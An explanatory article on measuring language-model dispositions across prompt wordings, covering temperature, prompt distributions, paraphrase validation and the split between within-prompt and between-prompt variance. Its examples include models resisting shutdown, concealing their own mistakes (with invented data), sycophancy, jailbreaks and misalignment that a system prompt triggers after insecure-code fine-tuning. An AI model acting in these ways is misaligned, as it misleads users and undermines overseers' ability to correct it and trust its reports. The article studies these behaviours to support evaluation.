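# Measuring a language model's dispositions when its behavior changes with the prompt

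## What is measured when a disposition depends on the prompt

A language model's propensity for a behavior is how often it behaves that way when it could do otherwise. AI safety researchers measure propensities for behaviors such as deceiving a user, complying with a harmful request or resisting shutdown, because developers and regulators want to know how a system will act once people rely on it. They usually write a situation in which the behavior is possible, run the model on it, and count how often the behavior occurs.

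How often a model gives a particular answer depends heavily on how the researcher words the prompt. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem that set individual interest against group interest, with 20 trials per version for each model. The models chose option B in 4.3% of answers to one version and 68.8% of answers to the other. Neither figure is the models' general rate of choosing B, and a researcher who had run only one version would have had no way of noticing that the wording mattered.

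A prompt here is everything the model receives before it answers: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the conversation so far, the available tools and the user's message. The context is the situation the prompt puts the model in, including its task, role, audience, stakes and oversight.

### From a prompt to a distribution over answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

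$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then picks the next token by what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt plus the tokens already drawn. So a prompt determines a probability distribution over every answer the model could give, and any single answer is one draw from it. Early draws can matter a great deal. For example, once an answer opens by admitting an error, the model can no longer give most of the answers that would have concealed it.

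$T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. As *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains, a higher temperature flattens the distribution and a lower one sharpens it. If one token is four times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is sixteen times as likely at 0.5 and only twice as likely at 2. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most likely token.

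Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor way to measure a propensity. Greedy decoding follows a single path, so a behavior that would appear in 30% of sampled answers appears either always or never. In practice, the output can still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0, a request to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The variation arose because the server processes many users' requests together in batches. The batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and rounding then makes the sums differ slightly. With arithmetic that did not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

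This hardware noise matters mainly when probability is already split between tokens. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that it shifts token probabilities noticeably when they lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and much less when they are close to 0 or 1.

Temperature can change the rate of a behavior, so a rate means little without the sampling settings. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four fairly small models on 876 harmful requests at several temperatures, with five random seeds at each. At temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of the requests, depending on the model, received different verdicts (refusal, partial help, or compliance) across seeds. At temperature 1, the range was 12% to 24%. Some of the disagreement at temperature 0 came from the judge, the second model that reads each response and decides whether it shows the behavior. Outright compliance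 was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, but Larsen suggests that this may reflect less coherent text rather than greater safety.

These dispositions can be measured because answering a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so each run of the same prompt starts from the same state. Fifty runs, each from a fresh copy of the prompt, therefore give fifty independent draws. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that this is unusual, since people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts and doctors cannot undo a treatment to try it again on the same patient. If a person were asked the same question fifty times, their later answers would largely depend on the earlier ones. When a product keeps notes between sessions or an agent edits files, the notes and files are part of the starting state, and the experimenter has to restore them before each run.

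### Propensity and capability

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be able to find the most productive allocation and still produce poor ones because it favors one gender or age group when assigning responsibilities.

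Capabilities and propensities call for different measurements. More of a capability is better, so a tester looks for the best performance the system can reach. For many propensities, both too much and too little are harmful. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, and $500 with a probability of 1%. The middle option has the highest expected value, but an overcautious system would take the $10 and a reckless one would gamble on the $500. The researchers therefore model a propensity as a position on a scale, and each task as having an "ideal band" on that scale within which success is likely. The rate at which a behavior occurs is a cruder measure. It assumes no underlying scale, so it is less useful for predicting results on new tasks, but it is convenient for measuring how often something happens.

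A rate can still reflect ability rather than propensity. A model that has not noticed its own mistake cannot conceal it, so its rate of concealment will be zero whether or not it is honest. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues list this confusion among the faults of current practice, and they wrote easy questions for their own tests so that a lack of ability would not limit the results. The definition of propensity includes the words "when it could do otherwise" for the same reason, so the tester has to show that the model could have acted either way.

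Researchers disagree about whether rates are the right thing to measure. In *Propensity Inference*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring how a rate changes when one feature of the situation changes, rather than the rate itself. Suppose a model resists shutdown in a scenario that researchers built to provoke resistance. The model may have a general propensity for self-preservation, or the scenario may be exploiting the fact that carefully crafted text can easily push a model into almost anything. The rate of resistance would be the same under both explanations, but rerunning the scenario without the threat to the model would help distinguish them.

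This seems right as an argument about explanation. Absolute rates still matter, though, because a hospital or bank about to deploy a model also needs to know how often its staff will encounter the behavior, whatever the cause. Both programs start from the rate at a given prompt.

### The rate at a prompt and what follows from it

Write $p(x)$ for the probability that the model shows the behavior when given prompt $x$, at fixed sampling settings:

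$$p(x) = \Pr\big[B(o)=1\big], \quad o \text{ drawn from the model's answers to } x$$

Here $B(o)$ equals 1 if the answer $o$ shows the behavior and 0 if it does not; usually a judge decides. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call $p(x)$ the elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers to one prompt and taking the fraction that show the behavior, though for some behaviors they could compute it directly from token probabilities. Although each answer is scored 0 or 1, $p(x)$ can lie anywhere between them. Jones and colleagues found many prompts for which it was below 0.01 but not zero, including attempted jailbreaks that the model mostly refused but that occasionally produced usable instructions.

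A claim about a model's behavior in general must also specify a prompt distribution $D$, which is the population of prompts the claim covers and how often each occurs. $D$ might be a month of requests to a customer-service assistant, or twenty rewordings of one question with equal weight. It is not a property of the model. Whoever runs the test chooses it, sometimes unintentionally. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that a single propensity score is sensitive to a benchmark's mixture of situations. The extreme case is a test set that researchers have tuned until the behavior appears. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behavior in the first versions of their scenarios and had to modify them to get any. AISI's summary of their study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, acknowledges the criticism that such deliberate searches leave unclear how common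 a behavior is "in the wild".

Given $p(x)$ and $D$, several summaries are available, and they answer different questions.

| Quantity | Definition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at a prompt | $p(x)$ | If this exact prompt comes up again, how often will the behavior follow? |
| Average propensity | mean of $p(x)$ over $D$ | What share of all answers will show the behavior? |
| Spread | standard deviation of $p(x)$ over $D$ | How far is the rate at one prompt likely to be from the average? |
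| Upper quantile | the value $Q(n)$ that $p(x)$ reaches or exceeds for a fraction $1/n$ of $D$ | How high is the rate among the worst 1 in $n$ prompts? |
| Worst-case rate | highest $p(x)$ over a stated set of prompts | How often could someone who picks the prompt get the behavior? |

Unlike an upper quantile, a worst-case rate has no definite meaning unless the set of prompts is stated, because adding prompts can raise the maximum but never lower it. Over all possible text, the worst-case rate would be close to 1 for many behaviors, since a prompt could simply instruct the model to produce them. An upper quantile is a property of $D$, so it does not change as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues use upper quantiles to forecast maximums that have not yet been observed. The 99th percentile roughly indicates the highest rate to expect among 100 prompts, and the 99.99th percentile roughly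 indicates the highest among 10,000.

### Two models with the same average

Two hypothetical models both have an average propensity to misbehave of 1%. The diffuse model misbehaves in 1% of its answers to every prompt. The concentrated model misbehaves in all of its answers to 1% of prompts and never on the rest.

| | Diffuse model | Concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Average propensity | 1% | 1% |
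| Standard deviation of $p(x)$ | 0 | about 10 percentage points |
| Rate at the median prompt | 1% | 0% |
| Share of prompts with a rate above 50% | 0% | 1% |
| Worst-case rate over all prompts in $D$ | 1% | 100% |

An evaluation that draws prompts at random from $D$ and takes one answer to each cannot distinguish the diffuse model from the concentrated one, however large it is. With either model, each answer independently has a 1% chance of being bad, so the probability of seeing at least one bad answer in a thousand is also the same. Sampling again from a prompt that has just produced a bad answer does distinguish them, because the diffuse model misbehaves again with probability 1% and the concentrated model with certainty.

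A user who gets a bad answer from the diffuse model can ask again and will almost certainly get a good one. But if a user's work falls within the concentrated model's bad 1%, the answer is bad every time, and an attacker who finds one of those prompts can use it at will. The concentrated model's average propensity also depends on which prompts it receives. If a new client raises the share of affected prompts to 10%, the average rises to 10%, while the diffuse model's stays at 1%. But the concentrated failure may be easier to repair if someone finds the prompts.

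Real models can come close to the concentrated case. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave far more widely. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked a standard set of open questions unrelated to code. Misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training mix. Then they added a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string, which slightly resembles the training data. With this prompt, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% for models trained on a mix with only 20% insecure code.

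A tester who used only the standard questions would have passed these models. The figures of 22.3% and 31.2% are also averages over questions that showed different patterns. As the share of insecure code rose, the overall rate climbed steadily, but on some questions it peaked partway and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues describe their setup as small-scale and artificial, so their rates are not estimates for any commercial product. Their results do show that a model can have a low average on a standard test and a high rate on similar prompts.

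### Sampling, wording and context

Two answers from the same model may differ because of random sampling, the wording of the prompt, or the context.

Repeated answers to an identical prompt vary because of random sampling. This variation is called the within-prompt variance, and averaging over more answers reduces its effect. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variance in outputs to variation within a single model, and warns that anyone who compares two prompts using one answer from each may mistake sampling noise for an effect of the prompt. Those tasks were creative, and the share could be quite different for a behavior such as deception.

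Wording varies when several prompts ask for the same thing in the same context. A collection of such prompts is a paraphrase set. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all prompts in the set to share the same task or rubric, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Context varies when the situation changes, for example when the user is a child instead of a colleague, or when nobody will review the work. Both kinds of change alter $p(x)$, so both contribute to the between-prompt variance, the variation of $p(x)$ from one prompt to another. No amount of resampling removes this variance. A standard formula splits the total variance into its within-prompt and between-prompt parts.

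Where researchers have compared these sources directly, context has tended to matter most. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between the same pairs of options while writing, say, a news article or a Reddit post. The writing task shifted the choices far more than paraphrasing or temperature did. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models pairs of conflicting persona instructions of equal authority and measured how far the mix of responses moved, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Rewording the phrase that joined the two instructions moved the mix by 0.02 to 0.08, depending on the model, while changing how the instructions related to each other moved it by 0.24 to 0.34. The first range probably underestimates the effect of wording, since the paraphrases changed only the connecting phrase.

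Experimenters partly decide for themselves whether a change to a prompt counts as a change in wording or in context. The two versions of the voting problem look like paraphrases because they were logically equivalent, but one emphasized individual risk and the other cooperation, so a reader could fairly call them different situations. Experimenters need to decide how to classify such a change before they collect answers. Otherwise, they could report the same 64-point gap as noise in one paper and as a discovery in another.

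### An invented example

The data below are invented. In each of ten situations, an assistant has made a mistake in its work and the user asks what it did. The assistant can recognize the mistake, and it can either disclose or conceal it. Each situation has a single prompt, and the experimenter samples 50 answers to each prompt at fixed settings. A judge marks every answer in which the assistant conceals the mistake.

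| Situation (invented data) | Answers sampled | Mistake concealed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 4 | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| 6 | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| 7 | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| 8 | 50 | 4 | 8% |
| 9 | 50 | 12 | 24% |
| 10 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| **All** | **500** | **50** | **10%** |

Each observed rate estimates $p(x)$ from only 50 draws, so the true value may be noticeably different. The average of 10% is for a prompt distribution in which the ten situations are equally common. This assumption comes from the test's design and isn't based on anything known about users.

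## Building a set of paraphrases that ask the same thing

Each situation in the invented data has only one prompt, so its rate of concealment may partly reflect the experimenter's wording. Sampling answers to several paraphrases of the prompt shows how much the rate depends on wording. But the paraphrases have to ask for the same thing, because a model that gives different answers to different questions isn't being inconsistent.

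### Writing the variants

Suppose that in one of the invented situations the assistant has emailed an invoice to the wrong client, and the user asks, "What happened with the invoice I asked you to send?" Before rewording this, the experimenter lists what must stay constant: the task, the mistake and what the assistant knows about it, the stakes for the user and the client, the options open to the assistant, and the format of the answer. The safest way to do this is to leave most of the prompt unchanged. When Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) prepared paraphrases for a test of gender bias in *Say It Another Way*, they reworded only the passage that sets the scene.

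People can write the variants by hand, but a language model is much faster. The large-scale version of the method dates to *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), when benchmarks typically used one instruction per task. Mizrahi and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to produce about 5,000 alternatives in three ways. The model reworded the original instruction, described the task and then wrote new instructions from the description, or split that second process across three separate requests.

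An annotator then read every paraphrase. For LMENTRY, a benchmark of simple language tasks such as writing a word without a certain letter, 90% were valid (2,186 of 2,429). For BIG-bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning problems, 84% were valid (2,209 of 2,615). No paraphrasing method was best on both benchmarks. Describing the task first gave 96% valid paraphrases on LMENTRY but only 81% on BBH.

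Researchers now give stricter instructions to the model that writes the paraphrases. The prompt in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) requires it to keep the "same intent, constraints, numbers, entities, and requirements". Chataigner and colleagues allow only one kind of change at a time, so a model told to vary prepositions may not also swap in synonyms. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, discard any paraphrase that shares 80% or more of its words with the original, because near copies would make the tested model look more consistent than it is.

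### Checking that the meaning survives

A paraphrase can lose a condition or gain an assumption and still read well, so the experimenter has to check each one against the original. The annotators for *Hallucination-R1* (2026) accepted a paraphrase only if it did not add, remove or change key entities, relations, conditions or the intent of the question. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) has a model check whether the two versions are interchangeable in the same context, carry the same assumptions and admit the same answer. Checking the assumptions is especially useful for behavioral tests. "Why did you send the invoice to the wrong client?" resembles the original question, but it shows that the user already knows about the mistake, which leaves the assistant little to conceal.

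Both *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* and Faghih and colleagues add a second check, for entailment. One text entails another if the second must hold whenever the first does. A request for a hotel under $200 entails a request for a hotel, but not the reverse, so checking both directions catches a paraphrase that drops the price limit. A small model scores each direction from 0 to 1, and a paraphrase must score above 0.75 in both.

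An easier option is to turn the two texts into vectors and measure their similarity. High similarity is weak evidence by itself that the texts ask the same thing, because two sentences can share a topic and nearly all their words but differ in one word that changes the meaning. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewordings of a judge's instructions had an average similarity of 0.93, above the usual threshold of 0.80. Human annotators gave the prompts an average score of 76 out of 100 for whether they required the same task.

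Well-designed automatic checks mostly agree with people. Faghih and colleagues had annotators review about 1,250 pairs that had passed the automatic check, and the annotators agreed with the check on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three annotators reviewed 328 pairs and found that 97.3% kept the original task. These shares are higher than those Mizrahi and colleagues reported, but the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison.

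The share of bad paraphrases that remain after automatic filtering also depends on the kind of change. Chataigner and colleagues required a paraphrase to follow the rewriting rule, keep the meaning and sound like something a real user would write. They compared their automatic filters with human annotations of 4,452 paraphrases. Among the paraphrases that passed the filters, people accepted 93% of the changes to a formal style but only 67% of the synonym substitutions and 43% of the switches between active and passive voice.

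It also helps to use different models to write and check the paraphrases, since a model that misses a shift in meaning while writing may miss it again while checking. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* used GPT-4.1-mini to write the paraphrases and two newer models to check them. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini for both jobs, though their human review suggests this did little harm.

The experimenter should then discard the failed paraphrases before looking at any answers. Otherwise, they may be tempted to blame strange results on a bad paraphrase and throw it out, which would hide the variation the set is meant to reveal. The annotators for *Binding Paraphrased Instructions* finished before anyone ran the agents.

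One invalid paraphrase can badly distort the measured rate of a rare behavior. In situation 3 of the invented data, the assistant concealed its mistake in 2% of answers. Suppose nine paraphrases keep that rate, but the tenth asks a different question and has a rate of 50%, like situation 10. The average is then (9 × 2% + 50%) / 10 = 6.8%, more than three times the right figure. Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that hand-checking was unnecessary because removing the invalid paraphrases barely changed how the models ranked, but that conclusion doesn't carry over to the rate of a rare behavior. Rankings barely changed because a few bad instructions hurt every model about equally.

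Finally, the experimenter samples the same number of answers to each surviving version, at fixed settings. A dozen versions may be enough for some purposes. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that results on ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions, were similar with 12 prompt templates and with more than 100.

### Where a paraphrase becomes a different question

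Changes to a prompt range from stray punctuation to a new framing of the whole request. The table shows some of them applied to the invoice question.

| Kind of change | Invented wording | Same question? |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | "what happened with the invoice I asked you to send" | Yes |
| Typos | "What hapened with teh invoice I asked you to send?" | Yes, unless a typo damages a name or number |
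| Synonyms | "What became of the invoice I told you to send?" | Usually |
| Sentence structure | "The invoice I asked you to send, what happened with it?" | Yes |
| Formal tone | "Could you please explain what happened with the invoice I asked you to send?" | Usually, though it may suggest a different kind of user |
| Negative sentiment | "I'm furious about that invoice. What happened with it?" | No, because honesty now looks more costly |
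| Leading question | "The invoice went out fine, didn't it?" | No, because the user now states a belief |
| Hypothetical framing | "Suppose you had sent my invoice to the wrong client. What would you tell me?" | No, because there is no longer a real mistake to disclose |

For tests of knowledge, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) treats a change to a prompt as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains the information needed to find it. A model checked 2,400 questions with typos, missing small words, or split or merged words against this rule, and only five failed. A question could fail if the change broke up a phrase such as "greater than".

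This rule depends on there being a correct answer, which most questions about dispositions don't have. A workable substitute is to check whether the new wording gives the model a reason to behave differently. For example, an angry user arguably gives the assistant a reason to conceal a mistake, but a missing question mark does not.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. It takes multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly and adds a sentence in favor of a wrong option. In three versions of the sentence, the user says "I believe the answer is", "My answer would be" or "I think the correct choice is", followed by the option. These versions belong in one paraphrase set, even though they may differ slightly in confidence, because in all three the same person makes the same claim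 without support, so the model has the same reasons to agree or disagree.

In another version, the user says a friend thought the answer was that option. The question and the option are the same, and most automatic similarity measures would probably rate the two sentences as close, but the model can now reject the belief without contradicting the user. *BASIL* (2025) treats a user's stated belief as new evidence and separately measures the effect of changing the belief from a third party's to the user's own. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) and *SWAY* (2026) both cite earlier experiments in which first-person claims produced more sycophancy. An experimenter who put both versions in the same paraphrase set would report a known effect of context as noise from wording.

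Whether two wordings count as paraphrases can depend on the test. One of the 12 templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* is "Which of the following answers do you prefer?" For a science question, this is an odd but harmless way to request the right answer. In a test of a model's values, replacing "Which is right?" with "Which do you prefer?" would change what the test measures.

### How large the effects of wording are

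Researchers disagree about how much a genuine paraphrase changes a model's answers. Mizrahi and colleagues found large effects in 2024. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in an instruction to write a word without a certain letter raised Flan-T5-XL's accuracy from 19% to 81% but lowered the smaller Flan-T5-large's from 54% to 12%. On a task that involved choosing a rhyme, changing a comma to a colon raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 8% to 85%. On one BBH task, the model T0pp ranked first with one instruction and ninth with another.

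Hua and colleagues argue that much of this reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks and scored the answers in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the traditional method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options and counts the most probable one as its choice, without looking at a written answer. With this method, the accuracy of Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the model wrote out its answer and a judge compared it with the correct one, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the traditional software already recognized different ways of writing the same expression, scores were stable under both methods.

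This explanation probably accounts for part of what Mizrahi and colleagues saw. They scored the BIG-bench tasks by exact text matching, so a right answer in an unexpected form counted as wrong, and they suspected an error in the official scoring script for one LMENTRY task. Hua and colleagues also tested Llama-2, an older model, and its standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2 when they switched to a judge, so it doesn't look as if the problem went away simply because models are newer.

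*Brittlebench*, published a year later, seems to suggest the opposite. Romanou and colleagues report that harmless changes to a prompt lowered average accuracy by as much as 21% in their main tests, and that a single kind of change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. They also attribute up to half of the variance in a model's results to the prompt, but this is an upper bound that includes some sampling noise because they ran each prompt only once.

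Paraphrasing causes very little of this. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the biggest losses from any single change came from putting five quotation marks before and after each prompt. With this change, Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.6 points on prompts without worked examples, and Qwen3 8B lost 27.3 points on prompts with them. Without worked examples, typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 4.3 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. The most damaging of three kinds of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points and those of most of the open-weight models by about 1 point or less. GPT-5 was the exception and lost 5.7 points, but Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning. They also suggest that model-written paraphrases may be unusually easy for other models because they standardize the language.

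Rigid scoring may contribute here too. The software in *Brittlebench* accepts only a letter inside an answer tag. When the prompts included worked examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7% with the added quotation marks, while guessing among four or five options would have scored 20% to 25%. A score that far below chance suggests that the model often failed to give an answer the software could read. That would be a problem in a product, but it is little evidence that the model understood the question differently.

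Faghih and colleagues help reconcile the results. They tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, using validated paraphrases and free-form answers. Average accuracy usually changed by 0 to 5 points, consistent with *Flaw or Artifact?* and the paraphrase results in *Brittlebench*. But for up to 23% of questions, the typical grade across the paraphrases differed from the grade on the original wording. These differences partly cancel out in the average because some answers go from right to wrong while others go from wrong to right.

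| Study | What changed | How answers were scored | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizrahi and colleagues | Wording and punctuation of instructions | Official script or exact match | Changes of more than 60 points for some pairs |
| Hua and colleagues | Wording and answer format | Option probabilities, then a judge | Standard deviation for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge falls from 28 points to 0.5 |
| Romanou and colleagues | Typos, padding, added text, paraphrases | Letter inside an answer tag | Up to 27.3 points for padding, 5.7 or less for paraphrases |
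| Faghih and colleagues | Validated paraphrases | Grading of free-form answers | Averages move by 0 to 5 points, but up to 23% of questions change grade |

The data in *Flaw or Artifact?* contain the same pattern. Human annotators checked the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates, and on 73% of the questions the answers were either all right or all wrong. Hua and colleagues cite this as evidence that templates hardly matter. But the template affected whether the model answered correctly on the other 27%, and on nearly half of the questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. Both studies took a single answer per wording at settings meant to remove randomness, so a change in wording could easily flip the answer when the model gave two answers nearly equal probability.

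The two sides are mostly measuring different things. With careful scoring, sound paraphrases have little effect on a model's average accuracy over hundreds of questions, but they can change its answer to a particular one. The changes to individual answers are more worrying for measuring dispositions, because behavioral tests often rely on a handful of elaborate scenarios, so opposite changes are much less likely to cancel out.

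Some of the changes that Faghih and colleagues recorded may even be changes in disposition. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's typical grade differed from its original grade on 21.8% of questions. Since it was right less than 10% of the time either way, many of these changes must have been between giving a wrong answer and not attempting one, which means the wording affected the model's willingness to guess.

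A judge also helps less in behavioral tests. In *Flaw or Artifact?* the judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the response matched it, but a judge of deception or harm has no such reference. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge model several equivalent sets of instructions. The judge labeled more responses harmful when the instructions called it a "seasoned content safety specialist" than when they called it a "senior AI safety evaluator", and the study could not establish which verdicts were more accurate. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* also found low agreement between reworded versions of a judge's instructions. Experimenters should therefore keep the judge's prompt fixed across the whole paraphrase set and check a sample of its verdicts by hand.

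### Evidence from tests of values and alignment

Few studies have applied paraphrase sets to dispositions directly. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) measured models' values with five versions of each prompt. The standard deviation across versions averaged 9.3% of the mean score when models described their own values on a questionnaire, and 2.5% when they chose what to do in concrete scenarios. At least on these tasks, wording seems to affect how a model describes itself more than what it decides.

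Participants in ARENA, a training program for AI safety researchers, made a broader attempt over five days in 2026. They ran 14 models on three alignment tests, covering honesty, sycophancy, and attempts to persuade users of harmful or false claims. They used GPT-4o-mini to write 26 variations of each base prompt, with changes ranging from formatting and typos to tone, sentiment and hypothetical framing. They expected deeper changes to have larger effects and more capable models to be more consistent.

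Neither expectation held up. The effects were mostly inconsistent, and a variation that made one model look worse on one test often had no effect, or the opposite effect, on other models or tests. In the sycophancy test, the wording probably had some effect, because almost all the models changed more between wordings than between repeats of the same prompt. Only hypothetical framing had a consistent effect. It increased sycophancy, especially in less capable models, though a few weak Llama models accounted for much of that trend.

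This design is too small to settle whether wording matters for alignment tests. The honesty and persuasion tests had two base prompts each, and the sycophancy test had three. The participants sampled 20 answers to each base prompt but only four to each variation. Four yes-or-no verdicts can only give a rate of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. If the true rate in situation 10 of the invented data were 50%, four answers to a paraphrase that changes nothing would still give 0% or 100% one time in eight, and the experimenter would see a shift of 50 points. Many of the models also scored near the top or bottom of the scale on the original prompts, so their scores could not move much further in that direction.

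With 14 models, 26 variations and three tests, there were also 1,092 comparisons. If no variation had any effect, about 55 of them would still pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. More answers per prompt would reduce this noise, but they wouldn't fix the shortage of base prompts. If hypothetical framing raises sycophancy on three questions, the cause could be something about those questions.

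The result for hypothetical framing is plausible, but it isn't good evidence that models are sensitive to paraphrasing. Making a prompt hypothetical implies that nothing real depends on the answer. That changes the stakes, so it should be classed as a change of context. The effect should also be tested properly. The ARENA design used about 870 answers per model, which would be enough to compare ordinary and hypothetical versions of 217 different base prompts, with two answers to each version.

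## Separating sampling randomness from the effect of the prompt

Two answers to each of many prompts usually give a better estimate of average propensity than many answers to a few prompts. If the situation in a prompt makes concealment more likely, it does so in every run of that prompt, so a fiftieth answer adds little to the estimate from the first forty-nine.

### The variance of an average

Suppose an experimenter draws $n$ prompts independently from a prompt distribution $D$, samples $k$ answers to each at fixed settings, and averages all $nk$ scores. Write $\mu$ for the average propensity that the experimenter wants to estimate, and $y_{ij}$ for the score (0 or 1) of answer $j$ to prompt $i$. Each score has three parts:

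$$y_{ij} = \mu + \big(p(x_i)-\mu\big) + \big(y_{ij}-p(x_i)\big)$$

The term $p(x_i)-\mu$ is the difference between the rate at prompt $i$ and the average rate, and all $k$ answers to that prompt share it. The last term is the randomness from sampling, which is independent for each answer.

The between-prompt variance $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of $p(x)$ over $D$. The within-prompt variance $\sigma_W^2$ is the mean over $D$ of $p(x)(1-p(x))$, because a score that equals 1 with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. Averaging $k$ answers to one prompt divides the sampling part by $k$ and leaves the shared part alone, so the observed rate at a prompt has variance $\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2/k$. Averaging $n$ independent rates of this kind divides the whole expression by $n$:

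$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{nk}$$

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true average. More prompts shrink both terms, but more answers per prompt shrink only the second, so the variance cannot fall below $\sigma_B^2/n$ however large $k$ becomes.

Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, derive the same formula for benchmarks, and their data can be used to check it. They sampled 50 answers to every question at a temperature of 0.7, giving 50 complete runs of each benchmark. Based on their standard errors for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,187 questions, the best and worst of 50 runs should differ by about 1.2 points for Qwen 2.5 7B and 1.5 for Ministral 8B. The reported gaps are 1.3 and 1.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives about 1 point, but the reported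 gap is 10. Random sampling can hardly explain that, so something else probably went wrong in one or more of the runs.

### The formula applied to the invented data

In the invented data, the assistant concealed its mistake in 50 of 500 answers. If the 500 answers were independent, the standard error of the 10% average would be $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/500}$, or 1.3 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval would run from 7.4% to 12.6%.

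The answers are not independent, because they come from ten prompts with fifty answers each. A better calculation treats each prompt's observed rate as a single observation. The ten rates (0, 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 8, 24 and 50%) have a standard deviation of 15.7 points. Dividing by $\sqrt{10}$ gives a standard error of 5.0 points, nearly four times the first figure. The 500 answers estimate the average about as precisely as 37 answers to 37 different prompts would.

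The observed rates differ partly because of sampling noise, which the experimenter can estimate and subtract:

1. The mean of $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ over the ten prompts, multiplied by 50/49 to correct for the finite number of answers, is 0.0692. This estimates $\sigma_W^2$.
2. Each observed rate averages 50 answers, so sampling contributes 0.0692/50 = 0.0014 to the variance of the observed rates.
3. The variance of the observed rates is 0.0246. Subtracting 0.0014 leaves 0.0232 as the estimate of $\sigma_B^2$, which is a standard deviation of about 15 points.

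Almost all the variation between the ten rates therefore comes from the prompts, not from sampling randomness. The experimenter can use the estimates of both components to predict the standard error of untested designs.

| Design (invented data) | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts, 5 answers each | 50 | 6.1 points |
| 10 prompts, 50 answers each | 500 | 5.0 points |
| 10 prompts, unlimited answers | unlimited | 4.8 points |
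| 50 prompts, 10 answers each | 500 | 2.5 points |
| 100 prompts, 5 answers each | 500 | 1.9 points |
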